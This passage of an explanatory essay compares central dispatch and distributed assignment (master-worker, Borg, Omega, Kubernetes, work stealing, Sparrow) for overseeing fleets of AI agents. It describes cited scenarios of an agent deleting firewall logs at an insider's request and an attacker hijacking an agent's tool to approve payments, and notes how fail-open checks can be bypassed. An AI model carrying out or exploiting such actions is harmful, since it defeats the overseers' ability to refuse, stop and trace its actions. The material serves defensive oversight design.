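# Central dispatch or distributed assignment: which suits the oversight of many AI agents

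## How work is shared among machines, and what an overseer needs

Load balancing means dividing tasks among computing units so that none is overloaded while others are idle. It matters wherever many machines work on one job. Web servers divide requests, processors in a supercomputer divide calculations, and AI agents (programs built on language models that plan and act over many steps towards a goal) now divide software projects and office work. One machine can assign all the tasks, or the machines can divide them among themselves.

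For most of computing history, the choice between central dispatch and distributed assignment was about speed and reliability, because a central machine can become a bottleneck and its failure can halt everything else. With AI agents, the choice also matters for oversight. The machine that hands out tasks looks like a natural oversight chokepoint, a place that all work of some kind must pass through, where someone can see, refuse or stop it. Whether the component that assigns work must also watch, permit and stop it is a separate question, which depends on what assignment involves.

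### Ways of assigning tasks

A static method assigns each task to a machine before the work starts. Round robin, for instance, gives the first task to the first machine, the second to the second, and so on, starting again after the last machine, however busy each one is. A dynamic method assigns tasks during the work. *Analysis of Workflow Schedulers in Simulated Distributed Environments* (2022) describes dynamic schedulers that can also take back a task and give it to a different worker. Static methods need few messages, but any fixed rule overloads some machines for certain task lengths, as the textbook chapter *Load Balancing* points out, and the length of an agent's task is hard to guess in advance.

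The master-worker scheme is among the most widely used dynamic methods. One master holds all the tasks at the start and assigns them to the workers, which are all idle at first. An idle worker sends the master a request, and the master replies with one task. When the worker returns the result, the master knows it is free again and can reply with the next task. Once the tasks run out, the master answers each request by saying that none are left. Nobody has to know beforehand how long a task will take, because a worker with a long task just returns later for its next one.

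A dispatcher is any component that assigns tasks, such as the master in a master-worker scheme. An orchestrator is a dispatcher that is an AI model. It splits a goal into tasks, assigns them to worker agents and combines the results. A fleet is many agents running at the same time, with a single operator unless stated otherwise.

In distributed assignment, each machine takes part in deciding who does which task. This can work with almost no communication. Every machine receives the same job description and scrambling rule, applies the rule to the list of task numbers, and takes its own block of the scrambled list. According to the textbook chapter, such random sharing among *p* machines keeps the heaviest expected load within a factor 1 + ε of the average if the total work is at least some constant times (*p* log *p*)/ε² times the longest single task. The dynamic counterpart of this static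 method is work stealing, in which idle machines take work from busy ones.

Some arrangements fall between central and distributed assignment. Workers can take tasks from a shared list, or use a shared counter that gives the number of the next task. No machine assigns the work, but every worker still has to access the same list or counter. Alternatively, an overall master can give large bundles of tasks to masters below it, which give smaller bundles to their own workers. The textbook chapter expresses reservations about this second arrangement because it loses the simplicity that made a master attractive.

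Agent systems can be divided the same way. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes a supervisor set-up, where one agent calls on specialised agents under it, from a swarm, where agents work at the same time and hand off to one another. The supervisor is a master in the old sense, and the swarm is a kind of distributed assignment. Both have coordination overhead, the extra computation or messages that several agents use compared with one agent on the same task.

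### How many workers one dispatcher can serve

Suppose that a dispatcher deals with one worker at a time and spends *s* seconds on each assignment, and that each task then takes a worker *t* seconds. A worker's full cycle lasts *s* + *t* seconds. In that time the dispatcher can make (*s* + *t*)/*s* assignments, so the largest number of workers it can keep busy is

1 + *t*/*s*.

With exactly that many workers, the dispatcher finishes serving the last one just as the first comes back. This is the saturation point, and adding more workers only makes the queue longer.

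*A Lightweight Model for Right-Sizing Master-Worker Applications*, by Kremer-Herman, Tovar and Thain, derives the same formula from throughput. In their model, the master spends *s* seconds per task sending data and fetching output, so it can complete at most 1/*s* tasks a second. One worker can complete at most 1/(*s* + *t*). Dividing the first rate by the second gives the number of workers the master can keep busy. They developed the model because users at the University of Notre Dame had asked for a thousand processor cores for jobs that could use only tens.

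If each task takes ten minutes (600 seconds), a software dispatcher that needs 50 milliseconds per assignment can keep 1 + 600/0.05 workers busy, or about 12,000. Simple dispatchers can be far faster. *Three Practical Workflow Schedulers for Easy Maximum Parallelism* (2021) measured one at 23 microseconds per task, or about 44,000 tasks a second, which would be enough to keep some 26 million workers busy on ten-minute tasks. An AI orchestrator is much slower. If it reasons for 20 seconds before each assignment, it can keep 1 + 600/20 = 31 workers busy. Preparing the next assignment while the worker is still occupied barely helps, because the orchestrator still spends 20 seconds on every task. A variant of the formula that Kremer-Herman and colleagues give for this "think time" yields 30.

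If that orchestrator has 100 workers, each one gets a new task only every 2,000 seconds. The worker is busy for 600 of those seconds and waits for the other 1,400. The fleet finishes 180 tasks an hour, the same as with 31 workers.

These figures are upper limits. *Bounds on Performance*, a textbook chapter on modelling computer systems as networks of queues, derives the same crossover in a more general form. Its upper bound assumes that no worker waits below the crossover, but real requests bunch together, so some workers queue well before the saturation point.

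The same chapter shows why faster workers do not help once the dispatcher is saturated. An insurance company was choosing an interim replacement for its office computers and expected one model to perform 1.5 to 2 times as well as the old machines. The new model cut disk time per job from 4.0 to 1.9 seconds, but its processor, which was the bottleneck, took 5.1 seconds per job instead of 4.6. Tests confirmed that it would do worse than the old machines with roughly fifteen or more terminals in use. If the agents in the orchestrator example above finished in five minutes instead of ten, the orchestrator would saturate at 16 agents instead of 31, and output would stay at 180 tasks an hour.

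One remedy is to hand out tasks in bundles. With *m* tasks, bundles of *b* and a longest task of *t* seconds, the dispatcher spends *sm*/*b* seconds on assignments, and the last bundle may keep one worker going for *bt* seconds after the others have finished. The sum is smallest when *b* is the square root of *sm*/*t*. For 10,000 ten-minute tasks and the 20-second orchestrator, the best bundle size is about 18 tasks, if deciding on a bundle takes no longer than deciding on a single task. The time spent on assignments falls from about 56 hours to about three. However, bundling makes it harder to supervise the fleet through its dispatcher, because each worker now goes about three hours between contacts.

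So far the centre has handled only tasks. But an agent's task consists of many actions, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message, and some may have to pass a permission check before they go ahead. If the centre spends *c* seconds checking each of a task's *k* actions, its time per task rises from *s* to *s* + *kc*, and the saturation point falls to 1 + *t*/(*s* + *kc*). The table uses *k* = 100.

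| What the centre does for each ten-minute task | Its time per task | Workers it can keep busy |
|---|---|---|
| Software assigns the task | 0.05 s | 12,001 |
| Software assigns the task and checks 100 actions at 0.05 s each | 5.05 s | 119 |
| AI orchestrator assigns the task | 20 s | 31 |
| AI orchestrator assigns the task and checks 100 actions at 2 s each | 220 s | 3 |

Checking every action reduces the software centre's capacity by 99 per cent and leaves the orchestrator with three workers, so there seems to be little reason to run a fleet under that much checking.

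However, one component does not have to both assign tasks and check actions. If the orchestrator only assigns, and ten copies of a separate checker divide the 200 seconds of checking among them, each copy spends 20 seconds per task and keeps pace with the orchestrator. This works as long as a checker can judge an action without knowing everything the other checkers have seen. Checking also need not hold up the whole task. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a system should work out which of an agent's planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and carry on with the rest. It warns that a bottleneck gives organisations a reason to oversee less.

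### Four things an overseer wants

Someone responsible for a fleet of agents wants to see what they are doing, permit or refuse particular actions, stop agents already at work, and trace each action to an agent and an accountable owner. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly requires records to help a competent person decide when to permit, halt, reverse or escalate an action, and to show who controlled each part of a workflow. Assigning a task does not automatically provide any of this.

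A master receives a request and later a result. *Predicting Efficiency in master-slave grid computing systems* (2012) models the exchange using only those messages and the task itself, which is enough for sharing work efficiently but does not show an observer what happens in between. With AI agents, even the master's list of workers may be incomplete. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, warns that operators may not always see when agents start secondary tasks, create sub-agents or pass work down long chains of delegation. An overseer therefore needs a separate channel for monitoring this activity, either from the agents or from the systems they act on. The level of detail also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a person who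 approves a plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, while a person who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

A dispatcher assigns tasks, but permissions apply to individual actions. In one scenario from the joint guidance, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch on every machine and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its access allows both. A dispatcher that matched requests to free workers would have passed this one along. Deleting the logs needed a separate check when the agent attempted it. The guidance also describes systems that check an agent's permissions only once, at start-up, so an attacker can later exploit an old "allow" decision. Not every action needs the same scrutiny. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using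 AI Agents* (2026) proposes letting low-risk reads through with a log entry, checking medium-risk operations on the server, and asking the owner again before payments, deletions, deployments and similar actions.

I think that in any master-worker scheme, assigning work differs most from overseeing it when work must be stopped, because the master's only built-in way to stop it is to hand out no more tasks.

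If 12,000 workers are busy when the stop order comes, their tasks keep running for five minutes on average and ten at most. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls for two things that would prevent this delay: a way to withdraw permission mid-workflow and an enforcement point that can block a call. A consent screen at the start provides neither, and an assignment has much the same limitation. *The Law of Stop* (2026) treats stopping as a separate subject from general oversight and cites Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that the overseer of a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state. The safe-state requirement makes stopping harder, because an agent cut off halfway through changing a database may leave it in a worse condition than one that finishes.

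A dispatcher can log which worker received which task, which seems to make tracing easier, but that log does not show who was really behind an action. In another of the joint guidance's scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity. The audit logs look legitimate. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and that a central system issue and track these identities. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would go further and deny access to any agent missing from a trusted registry, which would not need to assign tasks itself.

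A system that has one of the four may lack the others. For example, it may keep a complete record of a harmful payment but give nobody a way to stop the payment before it goes through. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) audited 63 publicly available artifacts of agent systems and found controls on tool use and records of actions much easier to inspect than the placement of checkpoints or the means of recovery. Because the audit covers only public material, deployed systems may have controls that it missed.

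This suggests looking for a chokepoint where agents act instead of where they are given tasks. A payroll agent described in IMDA's framework works this way. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets out which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Every action then passes through a protected area of hardware, which blocks anything outside those limits and records the attempt. Because the hardware does not assign tasks, the same check could also work for a swarm whose agents divide the work among themselves, provided they have no other route to the bank account.

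### When the centre fails

A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops the whole system. The master in a basic master-worker scheme is one, because if it fails, the workers finish the tasks they have and then sit idle. Distributed assignment removes that weakness, but a shared task list or a permission gate can bring it back. Such components belong to the control plane, the services that configure and direct a system. The control plane includes the dispatcher, the identity registry and the permission service, but not the agents that do the system's work, such as writing code.

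When a dispatcher fails, there is no choice about what happens next, but the designer of a permission check must decide in advance whether an outage will let every action through (failing open) or block every action (failing closed). An agent that takes 100 actions in each ten-minute task needs permission about every six seconds, so a fleet that fails closed stops almost at once. A fleet that fails open keeps working, but nobody can refuse any action, and an attacker can get past the check by taking it offline.

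IMDA recommends failing closed, which means denying actions by default when the approval system fails, for example because the human supervisors can't be reached. The joint guidance also recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, but it calls for designs in which agents keep some of their functions when others fail. A system can meet both aims if it distinguishes between actions, letting agents read files during an outage but holding payments and deletions. Reusing earlier approvals would keep more agents running, but it would also mean relying on the stale "allow" decisions that the guidance warns against, and an agent whose permission had just been withdrawn might keep acting.

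## Google's Borg: one master for thousands of machines

By 2015 Google had been running its software under central dispatchers for more than a decade. Its cluster manager, Borg, decides which machine runs which program, starts the program there and restarts it if it fails. The programs range from Gmail and web search to calculations that finish in seconds or days. Borg divides Google's machines into cells and gives each cell one master. The median cell has about 10,000 machines, and some are much larger, according to *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015).

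### From submission to a running task

Borg's users are Google's own developers and administrators. A user submits a job, made up of one or more tasks that all run the same program, and specifies the processor time, memory and disk space each task needs. Borg first checks the request against the user's quota, which is the most the user's jobs may request at a given priority, typically over a period of months. If the quota is too small, Borg rejects the job immediately. This check happens before Borg chooses any machines, and Verma and colleagues classify it as admission control rather than scheduling. It covers only amounts of resources, so it does not distinguish a harmful program from a useful one that requests the same amount.

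Once Borg admits the job, the master writes it to a durable store and adds its tasks to a queue. A scheduler works through the queue from high priority to low, alternating between users of equal priority so that one huge job does not hold up everyone behind it. For each task, it first finds machines that meet the requirements and have enough room, including room it could free by evicting lower-priority tasks. It then scores those machines. For example, a machine scores well if it already holds the task's program files or if using it spreads the job over different power supplies. If the highest-scoring machine lacks room, Borg kills lower-priority tasks there, starting with the lowest, and returns them to the queue.

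The Borglet, a program that runs on every machine, starts the task. The median time from submission to a running task is about 25 seconds. Installing the task's files takes about 80 per cent of that, which leaves about five seconds for everything else, including choosing a machine.

Borg's master contacts its machines, whereas in the basic master-worker scheme idle workers ask for tasks. The master polls the Borglet on each machine every few seconds to collect the machine's current state and deliver any orders. Because the master controls when machines report, thousands of machines that recover from a failure together cannot flood it with messages. If a Borglet misses several polls, the master marks the machine as down and reschedules its tasks on other machines.

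### How Google pushed the bottleneck back

Several cells receive more than 10,000 new tasks a minute. A dispatcher that handled them one at a time would have less than six milliseconds for each, and a simple one would have to examine every machine in the cell in that time. Early versions of the master accepted requests, scheduled tasks and communicated with the Borglets in a single loop. Google's engineers later moved the scheduler into a separate process with its own copy of the cell's state. The master applies each assignment the scheduler proposes unless it is no longer appropriate, for instance because the scheduler's copy was out of date. The scheduler reconsiders rejected assignments on its next pass.

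The engineers also reduced the work behind each decision. Scoring a machine takes a lot of computation, so the scheduler keeps old scores until the machine or the task changes, and it ignores small changes. The tasks of one job usually have identical requirements, so it does the calculation once for the whole group. It also examines machines in random order until it has found enough suitable ones, then picks the best of those. This resembles the sampling used by Sparrow, a scheduler without a master. Verma and colleagues tested these shortcuts by scheduling a cell's entire workload from scratch, which typically took a few hundred seconds with the shortcuts but had not finished after three days without them.

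An AI orchestrator could not count on the same savings. Caching and grouping work in Borg because so many of its tasks are alike, but the parts of a software project that an orchestrator assigns to its agents usually differ.

Reports from the machines also added to the master's load. The master exists in five copies, and each runs a helper, called a link shard, that communicates with some of the cell's Borglets. A Borglet always reports its machine's full state, so a lost message does no lasting damage, but the link shard passes on only the changes. Even in large cells, 95 per cent of polling intervals are under ten seconds.

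After these changes, a busy master needs 10 to 14 processor cores and up to 50 GiB of memory, which a single server can provide. Verma and colleagues did not know how far the central design could scale, because they had removed every limit they had approached.

The mix of work also helps. *Omega* (Schwarzkopf, Konwinski and colleagues, 2013) examined three Google clusters and found that more than 80 per cent of jobs were batch jobs, which do a calculation and end. But 55 to 80 per cent of the resources went to long-running services, and 20 to 40 per cent of the service jobs ran for over a month. Such a service occupies machines for weeks and rarely needs the scheduler, so in the saturation formula *t* is much larger than *s*. These long run times are less convenient for an overseer, because a service's admission check may be more than a month old.

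### How Google reduced the single point of failure

The five copies of the master, called replicas, also protect the cell against failure. They elect one replica as master, and only it can change the cell's state, for example by accepting a job or terminating a task. The replicas keep most of that state in memory and record it on their disks using Paxos, a procedure by which several computers agree on one sequence of changes even if some of them fail. Agreement requires a majority, so a cell with five replicas can lose two and keep working. *Under the hood*, an account of Amazon's cluster service by Jeedigunta, Kulkarni and Tripathi, describes the principle for a related procedure called Raft, in which a change takes effect only after most replicas have saved it. Any two majorities share at least one replica, so a new master can recover every change that took effect under the old one.

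If the elected master fails, electing a new one and handing over to it typically takes about ten seconds. In a big cell it can take up to a minute, because the new master has to rebuild part of its memory.

Five replicas of the master do not protect against an operator's mistake that affects all of them, so Google keeps each cell independent of the others. Verma and colleagues argue against larger cells mainly to contain such mistakes, not because the master lacks capacity. However, splitting a cell strands unused capacity in each part, so the same work needs significantly more machines.

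Borg's masters achieve 99.99 per cent availability in practice, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year. To achieve this, Google's engineers replicate each master, use admission control to prevent overload, and install the master with simple tools that depend on few other services.

### Running tasks outlive the master

Borg's running tasks continue even if all five replicas of the master fail, because a Borglet that loses contact with the master keeps operating normally. The tasks also survive the failure of the Borglet itself. This suits a company whose users should not notice when a scheduler crashes. While the master is down, though, nobody can submit or update a job, and tasks from broken machines have to wait to be restarted elsewhere.

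For oversight, the most important feature of Borg's design is that running tasks continue when the elected master fails, although no new work can start. Orders to terminate a task go through the master, so during a failure an overseer who relies on it can stop tasks only by going to the machines directly.

Kubernetes, an open-source cluster manager that Google's engineers built using lessons from Borg, behaves the same way. According to Kubernetes' *Troubleshooting Clusters*, users cannot start, update or stop programs while its central server is down, but programs already running should continue unless they depend on that server. Such a dependency contributed to OpenAI's outage in December 2024.

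A broken network connection can leave two copies of a task running. If a machine loses contact with the master but keeps working, the master starts its tasks elsewhere. The originals run until contact returns and the master sends the Borglet a command to kill them. A temporary duplicate of a web server does little harm, but two copies of an agent that pays invoices could pay them twice, and the master could not stop the copy on the isolated machine.

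Alternatively, the master could give each task a permit that expires unless the master renews it. The permit would have to outlast an ordinary change of master, so in a big Borg cell it could hardly be shorter than a minute. With five-minute permits, an agent that had lost contact would stop within five minutes, but an outage of the master longer than that would stop the entire fleet. That would be a bad tradeoff for Gmail, but it might be a good one for agents that can move money.

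### What the master gives an overseer

While Borg's master is up, it can stop tasks that have already started, whereas the master in the basic scheme can only withhold further tasks. Users can kill their own jobs, and administrators with special privileges can delete or modify any job in the cell. The master also evicts tasks to make room for more important ones.

These powers depend on the Borglet, which carries out the master's kill orders on each machine. The Borglet also kills tasks without an order if they try to exceed their memory limit. Since it continues to operate normally without the master, this limit should hold during an outage. A rule that the Borglet can apply by itself is therefore more dependable than one that needs a decision from the centre.

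Borg stops tasks fairly abruptly. A task can request a warning before Borg evicts it, to give it time to save its state and finish its current requests. Verma and colleagues report that the warning arrives about 80 per cent of the time. Google expects its applications to cope with sudden failures, but an AI agent killed without warning may not stop in a safe state.

Borg stores every job submission and task event, and detailed figures on each task's resource use. A task's network name contains its number, job, owner and cell, so an investigator can trace the task to an accountable person. Engineers can also restore the master to an earlier state and replay events in a simulator to find out why the master made a particular decision. Partly thanks to these tools, one engineer can look after a few tens of thousands of machines.

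But these records mostly cover when a task started, how much memory it used and how it ended. Its dealings with other systems appear only if the program logs them. A task that copied customer data without exceeding its limits would look healthy. An overseer of AI agents would need the permission checks on individual actions described earlier, which Borg's admission check cannot replace.

Borg also separates several roles that an outsider might attribute to "the master". It began as a single program. Over time, Google's engineers split off the main user interface and the scheduler, which picks a machine for each job, and added separate services for admission control and for archiving the system's actions. They did this to let the system grow, but it also means that an operator could tighten admission or improve the records without rewriting the scheduler.

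### Omega: several schedulers and one shared record

Omega, another Google design, uses several schedulers in parallel instead of one. Schwarzkopf and colleagues developed it mainly because Google's existing scheduler had become hard to change, although they also doubted that one scheduler could keep up with future clusters. Each Omega scheduler has its own frequently updated copy of the cell's state. It chooses machines for a job and then tries to write its choice into the shared record. If two schedulers claim the same space, at most one succeeds, and the other refreshes its copy and tries again. A scheduler that takes a long time to place a difficult service no longer delays short batch jobs, because another scheduler handles those.

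Schwarzkopf and colleagues tested the design in simulations based on the workloads of three Google clusters. With one scheduler for batch jobs and one for services, the clusters could handle about 2.5, 6 and 9.5 times their original rate of batch jobs. Dividing the batch work among more schedulers caused more conflicts, but the lighter load on each scheduler made up for them up to at least 32 schedulers.

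Slow decisions caused more trouble. In a replay of a week's work from one of Google's largest and busiest clusters, the service scheduler averaged at least one retry per job once it spent about ten seconds on each decision. Conflicts made it about 40 per cent busier than it would have been without them. The longer a scheduler takes to decide, the more the cluster has changed by the time it commits. AI orchestrators that each reasoned for 20 seconds over one shared task list could have the same problem, and each retry would take another 20 seconds.

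Omega has no central component that enforces policy for the whole cluster. Its schedulers must use the same definition of a full machine and the same scale of job importance, but each scheduler's own configuration limits how much it may claim. For the rest, Google relied partly on monitoring and on correcting violations afterwards. That may be good enough for sharing machines fairly, since an unfair allocation can be reversed, but a correction would come too late for a payment or a deletion.

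However, every claim still has to pass through the shared record, where validation code checks it against the common rules and an overseer could add more. Omega therefore has an oversight chokepoint without a central dispatcher. The chokepoint covers only the allocation of machines, so it has the same blind spot as Borg's admission check.

Schwarzkopf and colleagues concluded from the simulations that a single scheduler does not scale. Two years later, Verma and colleagues wrote that scalability had not yet been a problem for Borg. By then, though, Borg had become somewhat more like Omega. Its scheduler worked on a copy of the cell's state, the master could reject the scheduler's assignments, and Google had recently made it possible to use different schedulers for different kinds of work.

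### The largest Kubernetes clusters

Kubernetes separates roles further than Borg does. Its central API server only processes requests and updates the cluster's record, usually kept in a database called etcd. The scheduler and other management programs are clients of this server. Each machine, or node, runs a program called the kubelet, the counterpart of the Borglet. The scheduler assigns work to nodes in units called pods, which contain one or more programs that run together.

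*Running Kubernetes at Its Extremes* (Garrison, 2026) explains that open-source Kubernetes officially supports up to 5,000 nodes and 150,000 pods. Larger clusters can run, but without the project's usual response-time guarantees. Much of the load is unrelated to assigning work. Each kubelet confirms every ten seconds that its node is still running, so 5,000 nodes produce about 500 updates a second even when no pod starts or stops. Etcd also has a default storage limit of 2 GB. Once full, it accepts only reads and deletions until someone frees space.

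Cloud companies have gone far beyond 5,000 nodes, mostly by rebuilding the part that stores the record. In July 2025 Amazon announced support for clusters of up to 100,000 nodes, enough for 800,000 Nvidia GPUs. Jeedigunta and colleagues describe how Amazon moved the task of reaching agreement among replicas from etcd to an internal system and kept the database in memory. Amazon also put the busiest types of record into separate databases, which increased the rate of writes by up to five times. In tests the databases held more than 10 million objects. The scheduler still processes pods one after another, but after tuning it placed up to 500 a second, three times the arrival rate reported for Borg's busy cells.

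In November 2025 Google reported an experimental cluster of 130,000 nodes, twice the number it officially supported. Massri and Różacki (2025), in *How Google Does It*, attribute this scale to a new store built on Google's Spanner database and an API server that can answer many reads from memory. Confirming that the nodes were still running required 13,000 updates a second, while the cluster placed at most about 1,000 pods a second. A separate program, Kueue, decided when to admit each job, so the scheduler only had to place its pods.

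In the same test, Kueue evicted 39,000 pods in 93 seconds, or about 420 a second, to make room for more important jobs. At that rate, a central system would take about five minutes to stop one pod on each of the 130,000 nodes, if its control plane was working.

Google's next step was to keep most machines out of the central record. Bradstock and Singh (2026), in *What's new in GKE at Next '26*, announced Hypercluster, a service for selected customers in which one control plane manages a million chips across 256,000 nodes in several regions. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the machines that do the work, called runners, do not register with the API server. Each control node manages one or more runners, and the API server deals only with the control nodes. This is the arrangement of masters under a master from the previous section. It makes the fleet harder to observe because the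 runners lack the usual logging and monitoring programs.

Customers can also seal the runners, which prevents all administrators, including Google's, from logging in. Google Cloud's *GKE hypercluster* presents the service as a joint design with Anthropic that hides model weights from the cloud provider and the customer's own administrators. The customer specifies in advance which programs may run on a sealed machine, and the machine produces evidence that it is running approved code. Sealing protects the weights from insiders, but it also prevents administrators from logging in to investigate a misbehaving program.

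Finding machines is unlikely to be the slow part of running a fleet of AI agents. Bradstock and Singh report that Google's Kubernetes service can start 300 isolated environments for agents every second. An orchestrator that spends 20 seconds on each assignment would need an hour and 40 minutes to give all 300 agents work.

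## Work stealing and Sparrow: assignment without a master

Google's engineers kept Borg's single master and made it faster, but other designers have removed the master. In work stealing, idle processors take tasks from busy ones. In Sparrow, a scheduler from the University of California, Berkeley, many independent schedulers place tasks on the same machines without coordinating with one another. Both designs come close to the best possible speed, but neither has a component that tracks the state of the whole system.

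### How work stealing works

Each processor keeps its own queue of tasks and works from the bottom. If a task creates a subtask, the processor puts the parent task back at the bottom and starts on the subtask. A processor with an empty queue picks another processor at random and takes the task at the top of its queue. If that queue is empty too, it picks again. The top task is the oldest, and in a calculation that keeps splitting in two, the oldest task is usually the largest piece left. Stealing it can therefore keep a processor busy for a long time.

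In 1999 Blumofe and Leiserson, in *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing*, proved that the expected running time is at most

*T*₁/*P* + O(*T*∞).

Here *P* is the number of processors and *T*₁ is the time one processor would need for all the work, so *T*₁/*P* is the time needed if the work were shared perfectly. *T*∞ is the time the job would take with unlimited processors, which is the length of its longest chain of steps that must happen in order. O(*T*∞) means at most a constant times *T*∞. No scheduler can finish sooner than either *T*₁/*P* or *T*∞, so work stealing stays within a constant factor of the optimum.

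The proof divides the processors' total time into useful work, which takes *T*₁, and attempts to steal. The next step in the longest chain is always either running or close to the top of some queue, where a thief will soon reach it. Because thieves choose queues at random, a few times *P* attempts are usually enough to get that step done. The chain has *T*∞ steps, so the expected number of attempts is O(*P* × *T*∞). Thieves that pick the same queue have to wait for each other, but because they choose at random, waiting at most doubles the expected time spent stealing. Dividing the total time by *P* gives the bound.

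The expected amount of communication, in bytes, is at most

O(*P* × *T*∞ × (1 + *n*d) × *S*max).

*S*max is the size of the largest block of working memory that any task uses. A stolen task's block has to move with it. *n*d is the largest number of times any task must synchronise with its parent, for instance to hand back a result.

This bound does not depend on *T*₁, so a job with ten times as much work has the same limit on communication if its longest chain of dependent steps is the same length. Processors steal only when they run out of tasks, so no task moves while they all have their own. If processors instead push new tasks to others as they create them, tasks move even when every processor is busy, and communication can grow in proportion to *T*₁. A master likewise has to answer a request for every task.

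Blumofe and Leiserson also analysed a version with one central pool of tasks. In theory, it achieves the same running time if access to the pool adds no overhead. They judged it inefficient on all but small machines, because every processor would compete for the pool.

They built work stealing into Cilk, a programming language based on C, and found that *T*₁/*P* + *T*∞ predicted real running times accurately. If the same formula holds for 100 AI agents with 10,000 ten-minute tasks, and the longest chain contains six tasks, the job would take 1,000 + 60 minutes, or about 17 hours 40 minutes. With 1,000 agents it would take 100 + 60 minutes, so ten times as many agents would finish only 6.6 times as fast. At 20 seconds per assignment, the orchestrator from the first section would need about 56 hours just to hand out the tasks one by one.

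However, the orchestrator might use its 20 seconds to choose the right agent for each task, whereas a thief takes whatever is at the top of the queue. The theorem also covers only jobs in which each task passes results to the task that created it, which includes agents that report to whoever delegated to them but not agents that message each other freely. *S*max could also be large, because an agent that takes over a half-finished task needs its files and conversation. A fleet would do better to let agents steal only tasks that nobody has started.

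### Asking for work and offering it

Work stealing is receiver-initiated: a node with spare capacity looks for work to take, whereas in a sender-initiated system an overloaded node looks for somewhere to send its surplus. Eager, Lazowska and Zahorjan compared the two in 1986 and found that sender-initiated transfer performs better at low to moderate load and receiver-initiated transfer at high load.

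The reason is how often a random request succeeds. If 90 per cent of nodes are busy, an overloaded node needs ten tries on average to find an idle one, and most of those tries interrupt a node that has no room. An idle node will usually find work quickly. If 80 per cent of nodes are idle, the overloaded node succeeds four times out of five, while the idle nodes mostly send requests to each other. They also keep sending requests after the last task has finished, unless they receive a signal that the job is over, and detecting the end of the job takes more messages.

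### The power of two choices

A sender that knows nothing about the other nodes can simply choose one at random. Mathematicians model this by throwing *n* balls into *n* bins, where the balls are tasks and the bins are servers. As Mitzenmacher, Richa and Sitaraman explain in *The Power of Two Random Choices*, the fullest bin will almost certainly hold about

log *n* / log log *n*

balls. If each ball instead goes into the emptier of two random bins, or the emptiest of *d*, the maximum falls to

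log log *n* / log *d* + Θ(1),

where Θ(1) is a term that stays bounded as *n* grows. For a billion balls, Har-Peled (2024), in *The power of two choices*, gives a maximum of 13 with one choice and 4 with two.

The second choice helps so much because a ball can land high in a stack only if both of its bins are already that full. Suppose that one bin in ten holds at least three balls. A new ball becomes the fourth in its bin only if both choices hit such bins, and the chance of that is one in 100. By the same reasoning, roughly one bin in 10,000 reaches five balls and one in 100 million reaches six. The fraction squares at every level, so it drops below one bin in *n* after very few levels. A third choice helps much less than the second, since *d* enters the formula only through its logarithm.

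Real servers also finish tasks, which the ball model leaves out. Mitzenmacher's *The Power of Two Choices in Randomized Load Balancing* studies customers who join the shortest of *d* randomly chosen queues. When servers are busy 90 per cent of the time, a customer who picks one queue at random spends ten average service times waiting and being served. The formula for two choices gives about 2.6.

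### Sparrow

Sparrow applies this idea to jobs made of many short tasks. In their 2013 paper *Sparrow*, Ousterhout, Wendell and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 10,000 sixteen-core machines running 100-millisecond tasks could need more than a million assignments a second. They doubted that one scheduler could ever make that many.

Choosing between two machines separately for each task is not enough for such jobs, because a job finishes only when its slowest task does. If a fraction *ρ* of machines is busy and each task gets *d* separate probes, the chance that all *m* tasks find an idle machine is (1 − *ρ*^*d*)^*m*. For 100 tasks with two probes each, that is under 2 per cent even when only a fifth of the machines are busy. Sparrow therefore pools the probes for the whole job and uses the best machines it finds. With two probes per task, the pool contains enough idle machines on average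 as long as no more than half the cluster is busy.

Queue length is also a poor guide to waiting time. A scheduler that compares queue lengths will choose a machine with one 300-millisecond task over a machine with two 50-millisecond tasks, even though the wait is 200 milliseconds longer. Two schedulers may also find the same idle machine and both send it a task. Sparrow avoids both problems by assigning a task only when a machine is ready to run it, which Ousterhout and colleagues call late binding. Late binding should suit AI agents, whose task lengths are hard to predict.

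For a job of 100 tasks at two probes per task, the steps are as follows:

1. The scheduler sends probes to 200 machines chosen at random, and each machine puts a reservation at the end of its queue.
2. When the reservation reaches the front, the machine asks the scheduler for a task.
3. The first 100 machines to ask receive the 100 tasks.
4. The other 100 machines ask too, and the scheduler replies that no tasks are left.

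That makes 200 probes, 200 requests and 200 replies, or 600 messages. Sparrow reduces the total to about 500 by cancelling the remaining reservations as soon as the last task is sent. A master that answers one request per task would need only 200 messages. None of these counts includes the results. But a master has to handle the messages for every job, whereas Sparrow's operator can add schedulers freely because they never need to communicate with each other.

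In a simulation of 10,000 machines at 80 per cent load, jobs with separate probes for each task took more than 2.6 times as long as under a scheduler that knew the state of every machine. Pooling each job's probes reduced this to 1.92 times, and late binding brought job times within 5 per cent of that scheduler's.

Ousterhout and colleagues then tested Sparrow on 110 rented virtual machines, ten as schedulers and 100 as workers. Ten users ran business database queries that kept the cluster about 80 per cent busy. The median response time was 12 per cent above an ideal in which no task ever waited. No scheduler could have reached that ideal, because it ignored the time needed to send tasks to machines and the queues that form in busy moments. Sparrow did worse when very short and very long tasks were mixed, because idle machines were then harder to find. Short jobs slowed down very little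 on sixteen-core machines but noticeably on four-core machines.

The central scheduler that Sparrow replaced could assign at most about 1,500 tasks a second. That would be enough to keep 900,000 agents supplied with ten-minute tasks, so a fleet of agents is unlikely to need Sparrow for faster assignment alone. Permission checks are more likely to need spreading over many machines, since 12,000 agents that each act every six seconds require 2,000 checks a second.

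### Rules that need a view of the whole fleet

Ousterhout and colleagues are open about what Sparrow gives up. The table lists the main rules that it leaves out or only approximates.

| Rule | What Sparrow does |
|---|---|
| Keep one job's tasks away from machines running another job's | No support |
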